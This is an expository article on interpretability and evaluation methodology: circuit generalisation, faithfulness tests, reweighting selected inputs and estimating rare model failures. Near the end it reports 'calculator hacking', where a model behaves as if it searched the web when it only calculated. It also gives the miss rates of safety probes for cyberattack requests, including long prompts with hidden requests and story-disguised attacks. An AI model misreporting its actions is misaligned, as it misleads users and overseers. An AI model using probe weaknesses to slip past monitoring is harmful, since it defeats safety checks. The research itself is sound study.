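In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show that circuits can differ considerably without any sign of a different mechanism. In their main task, copying, the model reads a sequence like A B C D … A B C, where each letter stands for an unrelated word, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

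In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average edge overlap of 0.37, which is the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Circuits extracted from fresh samples of words within the same band overlapped by only 0.39. Nearly all of the difference between bands therefore also appeared between repeated extractions from one band, so the 0.37 overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

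The discovery method itself can produce such variation. It tests the connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. If two connections can do the same job, the method can delete either but not both, and a small difference in the inputs may decide which one stays.

The researchers next tested whether the connections found in only one band were useful only in that band. They started with the connections common to all five bands and added those specific to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Across the five models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%.

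They also found that the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the performance of the extracted circuits (not of the full model) in every model except the smallest. Keeping only the connections shared by all five conditions recovered just 14% to 71% of the circuits' performance, with the lowest figure for the largest model.

Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of the ten, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall depended on MLP layers. The table compares these six models with the Pythia models.

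| Measurement | Rare and common words (Pythia) | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same condition extracted again | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit of condition-specific connections that carries over | 81–97% | −6% |

The tests clearly detected the two separate routes. Mechanisms that differ less, or that compete within a pretrained model, could be harder to detect.

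A circuit found on one set of inputs may describe the model poorly on another, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on the rarer words got 92% of the more common words right, but circuits found on the more common words got only 72% of the rarer words right. The researchers attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits from rarer words contained more connections. Someone who extracted a circuit only from common words would still see a large loss of accuracy on rarer ones.

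These results conflict less with those of Rai and colleagues than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words but kept the template fixed, and their copying task is essentially the sequence task on which all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions. Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, again varying only word frequency, and 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over. One of the five models had a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.9 percentage points on the frequency band its circuits came from. Changing the words may often leave the mechanism unchanged, while changing the structure of the prompt is more likely to engage a different one, as with the attention heads in Leela that matter only for certain patterns of moves.

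### An agreement circuit that carries over to natural sentences

A circuit can still work when the structure of the input changes, though. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a single template to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. For example, "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is". They reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons process the subject's number (singular or plural), the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb.

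They measured the model's preference for the right verb as the log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities. This preference averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered it to 0.76. The circuit's necessity is the share of the preference that disappears, (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Replacing the activations with those from the matching sentence with "keys" changed the preference to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have given −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

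The researchers then tested the circuit on three templates they had not used to find it, two with relative clauses and one with nothing between the subject and the verb. Necessity was between 67% and 86%, and sufficiency between 78% and 89%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%, almost the same as on the original template. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same circuit in quite different sentences.

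However, the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. The researchers had to write a matching singular or plural version of each Wikipedia sentence by hand, so the 80 sentences may not be typical of ordinary text. Yao and colleagues do not regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, because a second attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

Wu and colleagues also studied agreement, and found template groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Both results could be right, even apart from the difference in models, because Wu and colleagues ranked connections throughout the network, whereas Yao and colleagues tested one route for a single piece of information. A model might identify the subject differently across templates but pass on the subject's number through the same head. Testing each template group's circuits on the other group's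 prompts would show whether the groups differ in function or only in which connections the method selected.

### Telling a different mechanism from a different description

Edge overlap is the easiest way to compare circuits, but it means little by itself. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two discovery methods. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Judging by overlap alone, it would seem that different tasks share a mechanism and that the two methods found different mechanisms for the same task.

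Extracting circuits again from new inputs in the same set gives a baseline for overlap. In Wu and colleagues' template groups, circuits from the same group are far more alike than circuits from different groups. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' frequency bands, circuits from the same band are hardly more alike than circuits from different bands. But even a difference well above the baseline may not affect what the circuits do. Among Rai and colleagues' circuit pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

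Testing each circuit on the other set's inputs measures its function directly, but a good score still needs a control. Li and Subramani found that many circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers are not specific to a task. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Such a circuit could transfer to new inputs because it contains parts used in almost every task. Researchers can rule this out by testing the circuit on an unrelated task, where it should fail. Rai and colleagues' addition circuit did fail on questions about boxes.

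Whether a circuit seems to generalise also depends on the size of its parts. With the same method, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each prompt, then counted the parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts. These shared parts made up a median of 89% of a prompt's circuit when the parts were heads and layers, but 4% when they were single neurons. The neuron circuits were also much more specific to their tasks.

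A lenient test can also make a circuit seem to transfer better than it does. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In their largest model, the lenient test raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 85 percentage points, so most of the accuracy it measured came from connections outside the core.

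Exchanging activations between the two sets does not require defining a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the activations at the last word of one prompt into a run on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same when both prompts came from the same band. The exchange worked best late in the network, where the model may already have retrieved the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words than that it finds the answer in the same way. Exchanges at earlier positions, where the model is still matching the repeated words, would test the latter more directly.

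The case for separate mechanisms is strongest when the two circuits differ more than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same input set, each circuit fails on the other set's inputs, and swapping the relevant activations between the sets disrupts the answer. If only the first condition holds, the circuits may be two descriptions of one mechanism.

### Testing the worst inputs

A circuit can do well on average over a new set of inputs and still fail badly on some of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 comparison prompts, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's,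 which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (Mary and John) | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Comparing years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 5.15 when the model is certain of a word and the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6%. The averages are high partly because the researchers combined prompts freely, whereas the original data for the Mary-and-John task kept the object and place the same within each pair.

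The worst prompts for the Mary-and-John circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, so tests on it may miss other failures. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same comparison prompt. That prompt contained a parameter called "file", which the circuit predicted even though the original prompt did not mention it. The year circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's.

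A moderately sized random sample is enough to find failures that are not extremely rare. The chance that n independent prompts include at least one from the worst 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 299. A tighter estimate of how bad the worst 1% are requires more prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. These guarantees apply only to the distribution the researcher samples from, so they don't cover a ninth object.

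Faithfulness scores for single prompts need more care than KL divergence, because they divide by the full model's response, which can be close to zero. Suppose that changing the subject of a sentence from plural to singular shifts the full model's preference between two verbs by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05. The faithfulness is 5 instead of the ideal 1, although the shifts differ by only 0.04. If the shifts are 0.8 and 0.4, the faithfulness is 0.5, which is closer to 1, but the difference is ten times as large. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's own response was weak. Researchers looking for the worst inputs should therefore rank them by the raw difference.

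### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

All of these faithfulness tests replace the activations outside the circuit, which changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements, not because it matches what the model normally does. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how close the circuit's predicted probabilities were to the full model's, using KL divergence. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, in the year-comparison task, a valid year. They counted the pairs in which the more faithful circuit gave such answers less often.

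The circuits were created by swapping some connections or heads in published circuits for others. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4% to 8% of pairs in four language-model tasks. The average loss was only 1 to 4 percentage points, and with 100 test prompts per task, some of the smallest losses may be noise. When the activations were replaced with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs in the year-comparison task, with an average loss of about 26 points.

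The researchers found reversals in 13% to 24% of pairs when the circuits came from four automatic discovery methods and the replacements came from other prompts. To test whether the replacements were responsible, they restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 persistent reversals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the reversals, although the 100 cases were not a random sample.

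Some reversals can arise only because the two measures weigh errors differently. Suppose one circuit has a divergence of 0.1 on 95 of 100 prompts and 10 on the other five, where its answers differ from the model's. Its average divergence is about 0.6. Another circuit has a divergence of 0.5 on every prompt and gives a different answer from the model on 20 of them, so it has the better average but matches the model less often. The rate of matching answers isn't a neutral standard either, since Geng and colleagues also replaced activations outside the circuit to calculate it.

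A fall in faithfulness on new inputs may have more than one cause. The drop from 0.93 to 0.27 in the box task could mean that Qwen2.5-7B uses different connections for the eighth object, or that the replacement activations in those prompts disrupt the circuit. Repeating the test with another kind of replacement, and counting how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, would help distinguish these explanations.

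## Inferring back to the full distribution

Testing a circuit on new inputs shows whether it works on those inputs. To estimate how often a mechanism matters across the target distribution, a researcher also needs to know what share of the distribution the tested inputs represent and have some information about the rest.

### What a selected set supports without further assumptions

Let q be the share of the target distribution that passes the selection rule. Let p be the mechanism's prevalence among inputs that pass and r its prevalence among inputs that don't. Over the whole target distribution,

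prevalence = qp + (1 − q)r.

An experiment on the selected set measures p but gives no information about r, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The prevalence in the full distribution is therefore between qp and qp + 1 − q.

In the chess study, 2.5% of the original 900,000 puzzles passed the filters (q = 0.025). In about 10% of these (p ≈ 0.10), removing a single attention weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. The prevalence of this effect over all 900,000 puzzles is therefore between about 0.25% and 97.75%. The width of this range is 1 − q, so testing more puzzles that pass the same filters would not narrow it.

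Information about the dropped puzzles does narrow it, even if the information is only a plausible assumption.

| What the researcher assumes or finds about the dropped puzzles | Prevalence over all 900,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25% to 97.75% |
| The effect is no more common than in the selected puzzles | 0.25% to 10% |
| The effect is at most half as common | 0.25% to 5.1% |
| The effect appears in 9 of 300 chosen at random (hypothetical) | about 1.6% to 5.7% |

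The assumption in the second row is plausible because the researchers chose the filters to find positions more likely to require look-ahead, but they did not report how common the effect is among the dropped puzzles. The last row is a 95% confidence interval, which shows that we could learn more about overall prevalence from 300 random puzzles in the dropped group than from the 22,500 selected ones.

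An average effect has similar bounds only if the effect itself is bounded. A change in probability is always between −1 and 1, so the average has a finite range even if we know nothing about the dropped inputs. But a change in log odds can be arbitrarily large, so the results on the 22,500 puzzles don't bound the average log-odds effect over the original 900,000.

The original puzzles are a tiny fraction of the positions in ordinary play. Lichess reports that it went through 600 million analysed games to create its collection of about 6.06 million puzzles. If an average game has 70 positions, only about one position in 7,000 became a puzzle. If the filters in the chess study kept 2.5% of those puzzles, the selected set would contain about one position in 280,000, and the bounds on prevalence would run from practically 0% to practically 100%.

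To estimate how common the effect is in ordinary games, researchers would also have to extend the measurement to positions with no single third move to look for.

### Reweighting the selected inputs

A researcher who knows how the selection rule changed the mix of inputs can restore the original mix by weighting. The simplest method is to divide the inputs into strata, measure the average effect in each stratum, and weight each average by the stratum's share of the target distribution.

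Jenner and colleagues divided their puzzles by whether the first two moves share a target square. Suppose, for illustration, that patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds by an average of 2.1 in puzzles with a shared square and 0.8 in the others. In the selected set, 83% of puzzles have a shared square, so the average is 0.83 × 2.1 + 0.17 × 0.8 = 1.88, which matches the reported figure. Since 47% of the original puzzles do, the reweighted average is 0.47 × 2.1 + 0.53 × 0.8 = 1.41.

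Researchers can get the same result by weighting individual inputs. Let X be the characteristics that define the strata, and let π(X) be the probability that the rule keeps an input with those characteristics. As *Data integration in causal inference* explains for clinical trials, each kept case gets a weight of one divided by its probability of selection:

E[t] = E[S × t / π(X)].

Dividing by π(X) works because each input in a stratum enters the sum with probability π(X), and the division cancels that factor. The chess filters kept about 4.4% of puzzles with a shared square and about 0.8% of the others, so each kept puzzle counts as about 23 puzzles in the first group and about 125 in the second.

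Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each input's weight. Here the 22,500 puzzles have an effective sample size of about 11,700, because 17% of them carry 53% of the total weight.

*Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* applies the same idea in medicine. The researchers wanted to extend the results of a trial in older adults to patients across England. They counted the people with each combination of characteristics in the trial and in primary care records, then used public figures to scale the record counts up to the national population. They used these counts to estimate each type of patient's chance of being in the trial.

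### When reweighting works

Medical researchers have studied these methods closely because trial participants often differ from the patients who later receive a treatment. According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, several past HIV trials under-represented African-American and Hispanic women and patients over 40. If a treatment works differently in these groups, its average effect in the trial will differ from that among all patients.

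Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, set out three conditions for extending a result. In terms of interpretability experiments, they are:

- **Exchangeability:** within each stratum, the inputs in the experiment have the same average effect as the inputs in the target distribution.
- **Positivity:** every stratum in the target distribution has some chance of selection.
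- **The same treatment:** the intervention, the measurement and the rest of the setup are the same in the experiment as in the target setting.

Degtiar and Rose use the term "generalizability" when the study sample comes from the target population, and "transportability" when at least part of the sample comes from elsewhere. Extending the chess results to the original 900,000 puzzles is an example of generalizability, while extending results from researcher-written sentences to the messages people send a chatbot is an example of transportability.

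*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) defines transportability as a licence to apply causal effects found in experiments to a population that researchers can only observe. It represents the differences between the two populations in a diagram and gives procedures for deciding whether the available data are enough to infer the effect. Interpretability researchers can usually run the same intervention on any input they can obtain, so they need transportability methods mainly for inputs they can't.

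Reweighting doesn't fully correct the chess estimate. The reweighted average of 1.41 assumes exchangeability, but the filters also select within each stratum. Among puzzles with a shared square, the ones that pass are those that are hard for the small network, and these probably have larger effects. If the dropped puzzles had average effects of only 0.5 with a shared square and 0.2 without one, the true average over all 900,000 puzzles would be about 0.38. Reweighting would then have lowered the estimate from 1.88 to 1.41, which is still nearly four times the true average.

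Exchangeability fails with broad strata. Dividing the puzzles further by the probability the small network gives to each correct move would make it more plausible. But the filter removed every puzzle in which that probability exceeded 10% for any of the player's moves, so the new strata above the cutoff would be empty. Positivity would then fail, because puzzles in those strata have zero probability of selection and their weight would be one divided by zero. The success filter and the forced-reply rule create empty strata in the same way.

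Positivity can also fail for a combination of characteristics. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) discusses a trial in which it fails for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use. Very small probabilities also cause problems, which is why *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) requires the chance of participation to be bounded away from zero. If a rule keeps only one in 10,000 inputs of some type, each kept input counts as 10,000, and one odd result can dominate the estimate.

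### What to do about empty strata

*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) compares three remedies. In its example, a clinic wants to know whether more patients would get tested for sexually transmitted infections if they were offered self-sampling kits by text message rather than invited to a walk-in service. The researchers used data from a real trial but deliberately removed the women. Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those sent to a walk-in service. In the simulated clinic, 57% of the patients were women.

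One remedy is to restrict the target population to men. This gives a valid answer to a narrower question, but the clinic still has to decide what to offer women. The equivalent for the chess study is to claim only that look-ahead matters in puzzles that would pass the filters, which is close to what Jenner and colleagues did. Researchers sometimes restrict the target less visibly by trimming inputs with extreme weights. *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes* points out that trimming shifts the target population.

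Another remedy is to leave gender out of the analysis, which assumes that the offer affects men and women equally. To do the same in the chess study, we would have to assume that look-ahead has the same effect in easy and hard puzzles. The researchers filtered out the easy puzzles because they expected the effect to differ.

Zivich and colleagues prefer to combine the trial data with an explicit model of the missing group that uses outside evidence and a range of plausible values. They argue that the other two remedies are special cases of this one, in which the model's adjustment for women is always zero, even though this one may seem to require the strongest assumptions. In their tests, the combined method recovered the right answer when the model of the missing group was well chosen, and the other two did not. For the chess puzzles, a researcher could assign the easy puzzles a range of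 possible effects and report how the overall estimate changes. But anyone with the network can test easy puzzles directly, so there is little reason to rely on such a model.

### A sampling design that allows inference

The difficulties with the chess estimate come from using the filters to discard inputs. Researchers can use the same filters to sort inputs instead:

1. Define the target distribution, including the comparison inputs. Méloux and colleagues treat a component's importance as an average over pairs of inputs and comparison inputs, so changing how either is chosen changes the quantity that the experiment estimates.
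2. Draw a large random sample from the target distribution. Run the inexpensive tests on every input, such as whether a weaker model solves it and whether the studied model does.
3. Divide the sample into strata by the results, and choose inputs at random from every stratum. Take a larger share of the hard ones, and record each stratum's probability of selection.
4. Run the interventions, report the result for each stratum, and weight the results to estimate the overall figure.
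5. Report how many inputs fall on each side of every filter, and repeat the analysis with different thresholds.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy for the weaker model, 9% are hard and 1% are very hard. A mechanism matters in 1% of the easy inputs, 10% of the hard ones and 60% of the very hard ones, so it matters in 2.4% of all inputs. A researcher who can run interventions on at most 3,000 inputs could divide them among the three groups in several ways.

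| Design | Easy, hard and very hard inputs | Expected cases of the mechanism | Standard error of the weighted prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,700, 270 and 30 | 72 | 0.28 points |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 of each | 710 | 0.30 points |
| Best for estimating prevalence | 2,210, 670 and 120 | 161 | 0.22 points |

Sampling equal numbers from each stratum gives the researcher nearly ten times as many cases to study as a simple random sample, and the estimate of prevalence is almost as precise. Without weighting, the estimate would be about 24%, ten times too high. The best design for estimating prevalence makes each stratum's sample size proportional to its share of the target distribution times the standard deviation within it. Researchers don't know these standard deviations in advance, but a small pilot study can provide rough values.

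Hard inputs are therefore not a problem in themselves. An experiment on very hard inputs alone would also find the mechanism efficiently, but including 1,000 easy inputs makes it possible to estimate how rare the mechanism is elsewhere.

Varying the thresholds shows how strongly a result depends on the filter. If lowering the small network's cutoff from 50% to 10% raised an effect's prevalence from 2% to 10%, readers would know not to expect the effect in 10% of ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues used a single set of thresholds, so their results can't show such a trend.

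The same approach can test whether two mechanisms are really linked. In *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021) look for associations that hold in every environment studied, such as genetic associations shared by populations with different ancestries. They warn that analysing each environment separately and keeping the findings common to all of them doesn't properly control the share of false discoveries, and they provide a test that does. An interpretability researcher could treat each threshold as an environment.

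But consistency across environments is weaker evidence if they all share a filter. In the hypothetical model with mechanisms A and B, keeping only right answers makes A active whenever B is inactive, and this would hold at every threshold for the weaker model. So at least one environment would have to include wrong answers.

### What it means to find no cases

A researcher may sample n inputs at random and find none on which a mechanism matters. If its true prevalence is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

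np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, finding no cases in 300 inputs means the prevalence is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 inputs, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

Interpretability experiments need a lot of compute to reach these numbers. Testing all 360 of Leela's attention heads separately on 3,000 positions takes more than a million runs of the network. Reading a probe takes only one run per input, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism affects the output. If the method detects only half of the real cases, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

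The rule covers only the distribution the researcher sampled. Finding no cases in 3,000 of the selected chess puzzles would limit the prevalence among selected puzzles to 0.1%, but the mechanism could still matter in all of the puzzles that the filters removed, which were 97.5% of the total. In a stratified sample, the limit applies to each stratum separately. If 1,000 inputs from a stratum that makes up 90% of the target show no cases, cases in that stratum could still make up to 0.27% of the target.

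### Inputs that are private or change over time

Most companies don't publish the messages that people send to their models, and even the companies can't sample future messages. In a study from OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well past traffic can substitute for future traffic. They sampled conversations at random from earlier ChatGPT deployments, kept each one up to one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the actual rates after the model's release. They studied behaviour rather than internal mechanisms, but research on either has to estimate how often something occurs in use.

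They compared this method with a set of prompts that had already caused misbehaviour in earlier models. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For the kinds of disallowed content whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the selected prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. (Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, the random sample was right 84% of the time.) Inputs that researchers select because they cause failures can therefore be a poor guide even to whether failures are becoming more common.

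The random sample did less well against a simple forecast that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were more accurate than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Williams and colleagues say this is partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real service, and estimate that without them their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test didn't meet the requirement that the treatment be the same in both settings. Similarly, sampling real messages isn't enough for an interpretability experiment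 if it leaves out the system prompt, tools or other conditions under which the model normally works.

The sample also had empty strata because it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and API use. Its estimates don't cover these cases, and reweighting the remaining conversations couldn't show, for example, how the model behaves when someone attaches a file.

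The mix of conversations also changes over time. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts. A researcher who estimates how often a mechanism matters in deployment should give the dates of the sample and repeat the measurement.

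Williams and colleagues also repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that researchers without access to private data can use. The resulting estimates differed from the actual rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat came from users of earlier ChatGPT models, so it may be a worse substitute for the traffic of other companies. An error of this size is tolerable for many questions about prevalence, and it is far smaller than the range from 0.25% to 97.75% in the chess example.

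Researchers may be able to improve on public data using only summary statistics. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* explains that researchers can weight a trial to match a target population without individual records from that population, if they know its share in each combination of a few characteristics. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) develops a more general method. An AI company could publish the shares of its traffic by language, length and topic, and outside researchers could weight public conversations to match. The company would not reveal any messages, but the weighting would work only if inputs within each category had similar effects in both sources.

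### Probes on deployment traffic

Developers who use probes to monitor deployed models find out what happens when inputs differ from the training set. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, so they trained most of the probes only on short ones. They then tested them on several kinds of input, including long prompts with a harmful request hidden in a large amount of code. The table shows the results for four probes.

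| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score for each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The four probes look about equally good at finding attacks in short prompts, but long prompts reveal opposite weaknesses. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 100-token harmful request makes up only one part in 9,000 of an average over all tokens, so it barely affects the result. A probe that uses the highest score won't miss the request, but it is also far more likely to find a high score somewhere in the harmless text.

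Averaging the probe's scores over short windows and taking the highest average works well on both short and long prompts, even with no long prompts in training. The design implicitly assumes that the probe responds to a harmful passage in much the same way whatever text surrounds it. This assumption is a model of the empty stratum, here long prompts, like the one Zivich and colleagues recommend, and the researchers could check it by testing the probe on long prompts. Their long attacks were synthetic, so real ones might differ. No probe was best on every kind of input, and the one they selected missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

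Error rates on separate test sets also don't show how often an alarm is correct in use. The selected probe flags 0.7% of harmless short prompts and catches about 91% of short attacks. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, then in a million requests the probe would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so about one alarm in 800 would be correct. To reduce false alarms, Kramár and colleagues send uncertain cases to a language model for a second check.

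A probe's output can change even when the inputs stay the same. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes under different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision, which slightly alter a model's activations. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancel. For instance, if 5% of verdicts go from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point although 9% of the verdicts have changed. Khatri found that the changes were symmetric and left the probes' ranking of inputs intact, so they matter little when estimating prevalence but more when selecting individual inputs for further study.

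### Estimating rare behaviours

In safety work, a rare failure can matter more than average behaviour. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, but at a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also expect that events developers never see in testing will become prominent in deployment.

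Stratified sampling can make such estimates practical if researchers know where failures are likely. Suppose a certain kind of request makes up one in 100,000 messages, and the model fails on 200 of 1,000 such requests. These failures occur in 0.2 × 1/100,000 of all messages, or two in a million. A simple random sample would need 500,000 messages to include one such failure on average. But the calculation requires a good estimate of how common the requests are, and it covers only failures on that kind of request. The rule of three still applies to failures on other requests.

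Other methods search for the rare cases automatically. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let a model write many responses and use its internal representations to shift effort periodically toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Interpretability can therefore help even when a probe is too unreliable to count failures. The probe may still be good enough to direct the search, because the method weights the responses to correct for the uneven sampling.

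**Forecasting from a small test.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from queries on which the model has not yet failed. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, which is the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for the highest scores

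ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. −ln p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line holds, it falls by another third each time the fraction of queries shrinks by a further factor of ten, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The riskiest 0.01% of queries should have probabilities above about 0.2%, and the riskiest 0.001% above about 1.7%. A test with 1,000 queries would provide the first two probabilities, and the last would be the forecast for 100,000 queries.

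Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For harmful requests, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is useful accuracy for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude. In principle, researchers could extrapolate the size of a mechanism's effect in a similar way, but they would first have to check that its largest values follow such a line.

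The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Filtering the test queries would break this assumption, since the ten highest scores would then come from the tail of a different distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. A probability of one in a million therefore means little unless the researcher also says which distribution of prompts it refers to.

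Researchers can also search directly for inputs that cause a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not show how probable it is. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong inputs.

The evidence developers need depends on whether a failure would happen by accident or be caused by an attacker. For accidental failures, they need to know the rate in ordinary use, which requires a weighted sample. But attackers don't choose prompts at random from ordinary traffic, and they can reuse one that works, so a single reproducible failure is enough to show a danger, even if ordinary users would almost never encounter it.
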